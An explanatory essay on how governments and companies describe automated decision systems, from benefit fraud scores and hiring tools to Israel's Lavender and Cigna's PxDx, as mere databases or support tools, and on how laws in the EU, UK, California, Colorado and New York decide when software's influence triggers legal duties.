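# How organizations describe AI decision systems in ways that minimize their role

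## What it means to minimize an AI system's role

Public agencies and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an investigator. A decision system is software of this kind: its output (a score, category, flag, forecast or recommendation) goes into a decision about a person. The organization that uses the system on people is the deployer, which is often a different body from the vendor that supplied it. Deployers have to describe their systems to legislators, courts, reporters and the people on the receiving end, and many of those descriptions are modest. The system is a database, a guide or a support tool, and a person decides. Such an account is a minimizing description when it makes the system's part in the decision look smaller than the evidence shows. (Some companies do the opposite and exaggerate the AI in their products to attract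 customers or investors.)

California's official description of its decision systems changed from one year to the next, though at least some of the software did not. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" decision systems, roughly those that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with serious effects on people. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded none, based on answers from nearly 200 agencies. The department's next edition, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six in use. One was COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, which the state's prisons had used for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*.

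### From data to effect

Software turns data about a person, such as age, past claims, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, into a score, usually a number that stands for a likelihood or a degree of need. Somebody chooses a threshold, so that everyone above 70, say, becomes "high risk". That choice can matter as much as the formula behind the score. A person or another program then acts on the category by opening an investigation, stopping a payment or moving a file down the queue, which affects the life of the person scored.

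California's prisons use the California Static Risk Assessment, which takes a prisoner's age, gender and criminal record and produces a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 disqualifies a prisoner from two community reentry programs and means "High Control" supervision on parole, according to the California Department of Technology's published entry. The corrections department cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

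A person usually acts between the category and the effect, which makes it harder to say who decided. For example, a hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month, and its software gives each one a fraud score from 0 to 100. The 900 claims that score 70 or less go straight to payment. The other 100 get a flag (an output that singles out a case for extra checks, delay or investigation), which immediately suspends payment. One caseworker has 20 hours a month for the flagged files, or 12 minutes each. The form on the screen already reads "refuse: high risk". To pay the claim instead, the caseworker must write a justification and get a supervisor to countersign it. By the end of the month, the caseworker has paid 4 claims and refused 96, and has signed all 100 decisions.

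The office's records don't show whether the caseworker decided those claims, because the forms and signatures would be identical in both of the following cases. If the caseworker would have refused 30 people when given the same files, a blank form and no scores, then the system turned at least 66 payments into refusals. If the caseworker would have refused the same 96 people anyway, then the system changed nothing for the flagged claimants apart from the suspended payments.

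Nobody opened the files for the other 900 claims before they went out, so the software alone decided them. If a manager lowers the threshold to 60, more people lose their payments for a while, although nobody has formed a new opinion about any of them.

### Functional role

A system's functional role is how much its output changes decisions, regardless of what anyone calls the system. Determining that role requires comparing the actual decisions with those the same people would have made without the output. Paperwork seldom shows what they would have decided, so measuring the role takes experiments or statistical tests. The agreement rate, which is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the system's output, is not enough to determine the role either. Among the flagged claims, it was 96 percent in both versions of the story.

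An AI system's technique does not determine its role, though people often confuse the two. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes two sorts of algorithm used in decision systems: rule-based ones, in which a programmer writes the instructions, and learning ones, which derive their rules from past data. Either sort can have a large role or none. A single spreadsheet rule that stops payment to everyone who missed an appointment has a larger role than a neural network whose forecasts nobody reads. Some legal definitions still depend partly on technique. California's definition covers processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and excludes databases and calculators. When the state's health care access agency withdrew a funding portal from the 2026 inventory, one reason it gave was that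 the portal used no such technique to determine eligibility. It also gave reasons that concerned the portal's role: the portal did not materially affect any individual, and it issued no simplified output that assisted or replaced human judgment.

A system's accuracy also doesn't show how much it influences decisions, since people can ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) describes an experiment by European Commission researchers in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants, who numbered 1,411 according to the European Commission's summary, were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. The quality of the advice therefore did not determine its influence. The size of that influence is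 less clear, because an earlier account of the project (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which may mean that they seldom followed either system.

Then there is formal authority, the right to decide, which deployers point to most often. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior, who can always overrule, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because her own guess would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

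E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where α is the fraction of B she can expect from the subordinate's favorite project and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term is the rubber-stamping. With probability (1 − E)·e the subordinate in effect makes the choice, and the superior's right to overrule stays fully intact throughout. Overload and urgency both push real authority downward.

Aghion and Tirole's model is about firms, but the caseworker with 12 minutes per file is plainly a superior with a low E. Their explanation of why the superior defers carries over badly, though. She defers because she knows that the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to her own, but a caseworker may have no idea how close the score's target (perhaps resemblance to past fraud cases) is to the legal question of whether this person qualifies.

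Even a well-informed person signing off on a decision may follow a recommendation they disagree with. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who is worse off for departing from a recommendation. Its example is a judge who believes a defendant poses a low risk but hesitates to release them when the recommendation is jail, for fear of the repercussions. Departing from a recommendation can also mean more paperwork. California parole agents may choose a different response to a violation from the one their software recommends, but they must then identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors to explain the choice. This rule has a good reason, which is to leave a record, but it also makes agreeing with the software less work than disagreeing.

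Automation bias is a different mechanism because it affects what the signer believes. It is the tendency to trust a machine's output and defer to it, even against other evidence. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, posted in 2025, connects it with rubber-stamping (human approval without real examination), which also happens when staff lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. Time pressure seems to matter, since *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. But studies don't always find the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which the workers had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether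 a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The possibility of automation bias is therefore a good reason to check what happens in a particular office, but it doesn't show that staff there defer to the system.

An AI system can also influence a decision before it is made. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the system may shift a person's attention and confidence even when that person keeps responsibility for the final decision. In the invented office, the caseworker already knows that each file is suspicious before opening it.

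### False, incomplete and disputed descriptions

Suppose a reporter asks the benefits office about its software, and the press officer answers, "No payment stops until a caseworker has looked at the claim." That is false, because the software's flag stops the payment before a caseworker looks at the claim.

"A caseworker makes the final decision on every flagged claim" is true, but it omits the 12 minutes, the pre-filled refusal and the extra work of paying the claim, so a listener will probably think the software matters less than it does. Most descriptions of a system as decision support, meaning that it informs a person who remains free to decide otherwise, can mislead in this way, and so can whole registers of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries in the Canadian government's AI register and concluded that the register presents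 AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making", with little about the discretion and training that the tools require. The study did not observe the systems in use, so its finding concerns what the entries omit, not how large any system's role is.

"The score is only one factor among many" is harder to classify. It could be accurate or badly misleading, depending on how much the other factors affect decisions, and the description is disputed until somebody tests that. For example, a public algorithm register describes Avola, a tool for assessing eligibility for benefits, as decision support for caseworkers who make the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept outputs that look objective. That may well be right, but the argument is based on an analysis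 of how the arrangement could fail, not on observation of the caseworkers, so the register's description is unproven rather than refuted.

None of the three labels implies an intent to mislead. The word "decision" has more than one meaning, and in computer science it can mean any answer an algorithm returns. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), for example, describes a bank's algorithm that "decides" a credit score and passes it as a recommendation to an employee, who makes the final decision. An engineer and a lawyer at that bank could honestly disagree about whether the algorithm decides.

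Sometimes the people who describe a system do not know how it is used. California's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that it was up to the agencies to interpret the inventory law, and that even where his department knew of a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it". Forms can also obscure a system's role. The Canadian register has fields for a system's capabilities, data sources and vendor, but an official can fill them in conscientiously and still tell readers little about what happens to a person after the system produces its output.

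Many officials sincerely believe that a human check works. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public without telling it what the human does. The paper quotes the researcher Ben Green, who calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively an "uninterrogated assumption". It also cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, overall, than the better of the two alone. The term "humanwashing", modeled on "greenwashing", suggests salesmanship, and some of the practice surely is, but an official who has never had cause to question the assumption will repeat it in good faith.

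### Ranking the evidence

Sorting descriptions in this way requires evidence from outside the press office, and some kinds deserve more trust than others. GAO's *Requirements* on evidence, which the US Government Accountability Office sets for government auditors, offer a starting point. What auditors inspect directly is generally more reliable than what they learn indirectly, original documents are better than copies, and a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is better than the management under examination. The standards do not rank court findings or academic studies. Extended to disputes over decision systems, their logic gives roughly this order:

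1. Official audits, because auditors with legal powers can often open case files, question staff and examine the system itself.
2. Court findings, which follow a contest between two sides over the evidence. A court answers only the legal question before it, though, and an allegation in a complaint is not a finding.
3. Internal documents such as manuals, emails and staff targets. Their authors were usually not writing for critics, which helps. Graduate School USA's *Evidence Tests, Types, and Sources in Government Auditing*, a training text, warns that documents can be incomplete, outdated or out of context, and a manual may describe a plan that staff never followed.
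4. Outside statistical studies, which can show a pattern across thousands of decisions that no single file reveals. They depend on whatever data the researchers could get and on assumptions about what would have happened without the system.
5. Anonymous testimony, which readers can rarely check for bias or direct knowledge. It still counts for something, since GAO also prefers testimony from people who can speak freely to testimony from people under threat, and an employee may be able to speak freely only without a name.

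This ranking of evidence is a starting assumption, and GAO warns that such contrasts are not enough on their own. A statistical study with access to every case record can outweigh an audit based only on interviews with managers, and several employees who independently describe the same quota are stronger evidence than one.

The deployer's own account is also evidence. GAO tells auditors who rely on officials' information to find out what those officials did to make sure it was reliable. For a claim that staff review every case, that would mean asking how long the reviews take and what share of the system's recommendations staff do not follow (the override rate).

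## Legal rules that depend on how much the system decides

Many legal duties to warn people, test for bias or offer an appeal apply only when software's influence on a decision passes a stated level, so an organization that describes its system's role as smaller may have fewer duties. Lawyers discuss this openly. National Law Review, a legal news site, explains that a business can use decision technology without falling under California's privacy rules, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities", as long as people are sufficiently involved. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, many organizations have looked to one clause of the EU's AI Act as a way out of its high-risk category.

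None of this is improper in itself. A business that gives its reviewers time, training and authority reduces the software's role in decisions, which is presumably what lawmakers wanted. But a business can sometimes get the same legal result by rewriting a manual without changing how it makes decisions. Most of these rules rely on self-classification, in which the organization judges whether its own system is covered until a regulator or court disagrees.

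### Rules that a human reviewer can switch off

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the narrowest wording. It restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it would not cover a decision that an employee approved with one click, but European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018. Their guidelines rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's top court went further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as the decision itself when a lender draws strongly on it.

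The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Organizations may generally automate a decision that doesn't use sensitive data, such as health records, if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result.

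California's privacy rules for businesses work in much the same way, though an early draft was broader. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote them for "automated decisionmaking technology". In the draft, CPPA (2024) included software that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, such as by producing a score that a human reviewer uses as a "primary factor". The final text covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisionmaking, which means using the output to decide without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

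The draft rule plainly covered a score that a reviewer relies on heavily, but the final rule may not, even though the software is the same.

### Rules about the weight of the output

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain hiring tools and to notify candidates. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, a phrase the city's implementing rule defines more narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A score weighted at 40 percent alongside two criteria at 30 percent each is covered, but a score weighted equally with two other criteria is not. Recruiters rarely use explicit weights, so in many offices whether the law applies depends on the employer's own impression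 of its process.

The White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern the federal government's own use of AI. Under the memo, a system is "high-impact" and requires extra safeguards when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo says "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and an output need not outweigh everything else. However, an agency that considers its system a minor input can conclude that the safeguards don't apply.

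### Rules that a reviewer does not switch off

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose. It lists sensitive uses, hiring among them, and treats AI intended for those uses as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, documentation and oversight. Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That looks like a generous exit for anything called decision support, but the conditions attached to it are restrictive. The system must do one of the following:

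- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions.

In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission interpreted the exemption strictly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, adding a human reviewer "has no effect on the classification" because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Small differences in what the software does can still matter. Software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job advertisement can qualify as a narrow procedural task, but software that works out the qualifications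 itself does not.

Law firms read the draft somewhat differently. Data Protection Report treats the four conditions as the only grounds for exemption from high-risk status, whatever a system's actual influence. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* treats material influence as the key issue, and concludes that a hiring tool may be high-risk when its output heavily influences who advances, even if a recruiter formally decides. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

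A vendor's words have direct legal force under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's "intended purpose" is the use the vendor specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them.

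The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, kept the exemption in Article 6(3) but delayed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties for the listed high-risk uses now begin on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring vendors to register systems that the vendors themselves had judged exempt. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that EU legislators rejected this, so those systems must still appear in the EU database.

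Colorado's new law comes closest to directly testing a system's functional role. In May 2026, the state replaced its broad 2024 AI act, which had not yet taken effect, with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers technology that deployers use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". The law excludes clerical uses and tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review.

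Adding a human reviewer does not take a system outside Colorado's law. The deployer must provide human review to a person after a bad outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

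The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), the law behind the state's inventory, has the broadest wording. It covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so even modest assistance is enough. But the legislature's own briefing paper, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 302* (2023), opened by describing systems used "to replace human decision making". A law limited to those systems would have been much narrower.

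Several of these laws also exclude ordinary office software by name. AB 302 excludes databases unconditionally. Colorado also excludes databases, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning. California's privacy rules exclude both only if they don't replace human decisionmaking, according to National Law Review. This last approach seems the soundest because the exclusion depends on what the software does, so a deployer gains nothing by calling a system a database.

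### One hiring score under eight rules

Suppose a retailer receives 500 applications for a job. A vendor's software analyzes each applicant's CV and recorded answers, produces a score from 0 to 100, and marks 60 people "advance" and 440 "reject". The retailer describes the score as "support for our recruiters", and one recruiter makes the final decisions. She opens the files of the 60 and of 20 others who narrowly missed, then rejects 6 of the 60 and advances 4 of the 20. The retailer rejects the other 420 people without anyone opening their files. The recruiter has followed the software in 490 of 500 cases, an override rate of 2 percent.

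The table's entries are written as if the retailer operated in each place. M-25-21 and AB 302 bind only public agencies, so their entries describe a hypothetical agency using the same software in the same way.

| Rule | Operative words | Does the score fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" automated | Probably yes for the 420 unopened files, probably no for the 80 the recruiter read |
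| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | no "meaningful human involvement" | Probably the same split |
| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Yes for the 420, since nobody analyzed other information about them; no for the 80 if the recruiter understands the score |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Yes, because the recruiter relied on the output alone for most applicants |
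| M-25-21 | "principal basis" | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | not "materially influencing the outcome" | Yes. The system is high-risk, because it scores applicants' answers and profiles them |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Almost certainly yes |
| California AB 302 | "assist or replace" | Yes |

The retailer could change some of these answers with little work. Suppose it tells the recruiter to open every file, and she spends 20 seconds on each of the remaining 420. This takes her 2 hours and 20 minutes, and she changes nothing, so the same 58 people get interviews. The retailer can then argue that a person with authority looked at other information in every case, which might satisfy California's privacy rules. The argument is weaker under the European guidelines, where the test is whether she had any actual influence on the result. In New York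 City, the retailer can say that the score was one criterion among several and did not outweigh the rest.

Her extra reading would make no difference under the AI Act, and renaming the product shouldn't either. The Commission's draft lists CV parsers, which extract information from a CV, among the systems that can qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, so a vendor might want to sell this software as a parser. But it would still score and rank applicants, which the draft treats as high-risk.

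The opposite case is harder. Suppose the recruiter decides the same cases in a blind review, without seeing the scores, and picks the same 58 people. The score then had no functional role in who got an interview. AB 302 would still cover an agency's use of the score because it was meant to assist. In Colorado, a deployer could argue that the score never affected the outcome, though the statute names scoring as one way of affecting it. The state's attorney general may issue rules on the phrase, including presumptions. A presumption would matter a great deal here because rejected applicants cannot run a blind review.

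### Medical software, where "support" is a legal category

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, so developers can sell it without the FDA's permission.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must display, analyze or print medical information. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, so a tool that advises patients directly remains a device. Finally, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and the developer must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on that recommendation.

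That fourth condition tests what the developer intends and what the software shows, rather than the role the software plays in doctors' decisions. Under this wording, software doesn't become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation. The FDA partly compensates by taking automation bias into account. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time for review.

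The FDA changed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Critics complained that this made developers "engineer artificial choice into tools" even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The complaint has some force, because a developer could in principle avoid device regulation by adding two weak alternatives to a recommendation, even though doctors would keep choosing the first option.

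Under the new guidance, software with a specific single output still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) ask why the agency didn't read the exemption more broadly, though they note that choosing not to enforce the rules lets it withdraw the leniency later. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can now avoid review, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot, and they find it unclear where the cutoff lies. They also question whether the FDA, which sought no public comment on the changes, has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores that nobody has properly validated may endanger patients.

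### How much influence should trigger a duty

The usual argument for narrow tests is that broad ones cost companies too much. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that critics of Colorado's 2024 act warned it would burden companies heavily, and that many in the technology industry said firms would avoid doing business in the state. These forecasts came from interested parties and can't be checked, because the law never took effect. A stronger argument is that broad tests cover trivial tools. Almost any office software assists with some decision, and if every letter carries a notice that a computer was involved, people will stop reading the notices. Colorado's drafters evidently saw this problem, because they excluded tools ranging from spell-checkers to routine scheduling. A narrow test can also reward deployers for putting a competent reviewer in charge, provided the law defines review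 strictly enough.

Supporters of broad tests point to the harm automated systems have caused. The California committee's analysis of AB 302 cited a Michigan unemployment system that wrongly accused 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Most narrow tests would probably have covered that system too, because it ran with minimal employee oversight. COMPAS, which the committee also cited, is a stronger argument for a broad test. Officials use its scores but keep the power to decide, so a test limited to full automation could miss it.

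The better argument for broad tests is that outsiders can more easily show they are met. Under a narrow test, the public must prove that software replaced someone's judgment before the deployer has to disclose anything about the system's role. That proof requires review times, override rates and preferably a blind review, and the deployer holds all of those records. Under a broad test, the public only has to show that somebody used the output in the decision, which a contract or a screenshot can often establish.

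Much of the conflict goes away when the duties are light. AB 302 required only an inventory, and its committee analysis listed no registered opposition. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes how Colorado in 2026 kept a fairly broad trigger but replaced much of the governance required by the earlier act with notices, records and human review. It would probably make sense to apply cheap duties such as disclosure to any real use of a system, and expensive ones such as outside audits only to systems with more influence. The effect of even a broad trigger depends on who applies it, though, as California's empty first inventory showed.

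## Calling the system a database, a spreadsheet or a sorting tool

A database or spreadsheet can be part of a decision system, but some of the laws above exclude both by name, and most people think of them as harmless office equipment. The imaginary benefits office keeps its fraud scores in a database, so its press officer could truthfully call the software "a database of claims". A listener would picture stored information and wouldn't learn that a score above 70 stops somebody's payment.

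Calling a system a database, a spreadsheet or a sorting tool names one of its components, or a familiar technology, but leaves out what its output triggers. Such descriptions are hard to refute because they are often accurate, though incomplete. The technique a system uses doesn't determine what role it plays, so tracing an entry from when it appears to when something happens to the person is more useful than arguing about whether the software is "really" AI.

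### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets for bombing. The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. The army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said the database was not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

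In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), sources described a quite different system, which learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. It scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects, figures that Fortune (2024) also reported.

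Early in the war, according to the sources, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had picked someone or examining the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one source calls the human staff a "rubber stamp" and recalls spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing. The source used that time to check that the target was male. According to The Conversation's summary of the report, another program, Where's Daddy?, then tracked the marked people and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

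The sources also told +972 that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names before approving this use, and had judged about 90 percent of them correct. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants, even by the army's own definition. One source said the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

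All of this rests on anonymous testimony, not on an audit or a court finding. The Conversation counts six unnamed intelligence sources, and the Guardian relied on the same six, so its report is not independent confirmation. Fortune could not verify their accounts. Still, several people described the same practice in detail. *'Lavender'* also identifies the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book that argued for a machine that could quickly generate thousands of potential targets. The book makes the sources' accounts more plausible, but it doesn't show what the army later built.

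The army has since published a longer account, last updated in October 2026. IDF (2024) describes a process with several separate approvals. A trained analyst identifies a target, and an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification. An operational commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike. The commander must consider the expected military advantage and the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The army describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts connect existing pieces of intelligence, and says nobody may treat a person's inclusion in it as sufficient grounds for an attack.

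Parts of the two accounts are compatible. The army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what officers did under those procedures in the first weeks of the war. Three people can approve a target in sequence without any of them looking closely, particularly if each assumes that another has. The word "database" also has some basis. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, the Guardian's sources said that Lavender created a database of tens of thousands of people, mostly marked as low-ranking members of Hamas's military wing. The sources disputed how the names got into it and what officers did with them.

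The army says Lavender cannot be the "sole basis" for identifying a target, but even a minimal human check would meet that standard. Laws that cover only "solely" automated decisions have the same gap. Even in the sources' account, an officer also checked that the target was a man, so Lavender wasn't quite the sole basis.

The accounts do conflict on one point. The army denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but a score from 1 to 100 for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group is such a prediction. A separate program might have produced the scores and passed them to the database, but the army has not offered that explanation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

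The army could settle much of this by releasing its own records. The most useful records would show what share of marked people analysts rejected and how long they spent on each name, but the IDF's account gives neither figure. The "database" description will remain disputed until someone outside the army sees such records. It is also incomplete, because it omits any scoring and leaves out most of how an entry leads to a strike.

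International rules on autonomous weapons may not cover software that marks a person as a target and leaves the strike to a commander. Working drafts from the UN talks in Geneva have described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention. The software would probably fall outside that description, even if someone checks the name only briefly.

### Cigna's PxDx

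The evidence about PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much better because reporters obtained internal documents and Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has described the system in court. Cigna applies it to bills for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. A doctor's bill contains one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. The software checks whether Cigna accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, is asked to sign off on a denial.

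In a press release, Cigna (2023) called this software "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna's fact sheet calls it "simple sorting technology" that has existed for more than a decade. A lookup of this kind is a rule-based algorithm, though Cigna may have meant only that the software doesn't learn from data. Even simple sorting matters a great deal if every claim sorted into one group goes unpaid.

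Cigna was responding to an investigation that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in March 2023. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took 10 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

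The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, saw little of this. He received a letter in which a Cigna medical director refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test justified, and Cigna paid, but few patients go that far. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial.

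Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the claim that its doctors deny requests without examining them. Its fact sheet makes several points in the system's favor:

- The review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care.
- Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, and PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims.
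- Patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill after a denial.
- Medicare, the federal insurance program, uses a similar process.

The first and third points concern how much harm a denial does, which is a fair issue but separate from who decides. ProPublica disputes the comparison with Medicare, whose automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna offers the 94 percent figure as reassurance, and it does show that PxDx usually leads to payment. But it also shows that software alone settles 94 percent of the claims it handles, which is a substantial role. The figure is consistent with ProPublica's count, since 300,000 denials would be 6 percent of 5 million claims.

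Several patients sued, arguing that PxDx had determined whether their care was medically necessary, although their insurance plans promised that a medical director would. Cigna replied that its doctors used PxDx, so a medical director had made each decision. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as unnecessary.

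The ruling is important for how courts may read promises of human review, but it did not establish how Cigna's doctors behaved. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, including the 1.2-second figure. Cigna won on other points. A company medical officer swore that every PxDx denial comes with a particular kind of letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed their claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' demands for benefits because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to coverage.

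In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary", which goes well beyond sorting. Later that month, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors examine the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The patient's medical file is not on that list, which matches what the former employees described. That leaves the two sides disagreeing about how long the doctors looked and whether checking the codes and policy amounts to a doctor's decision.

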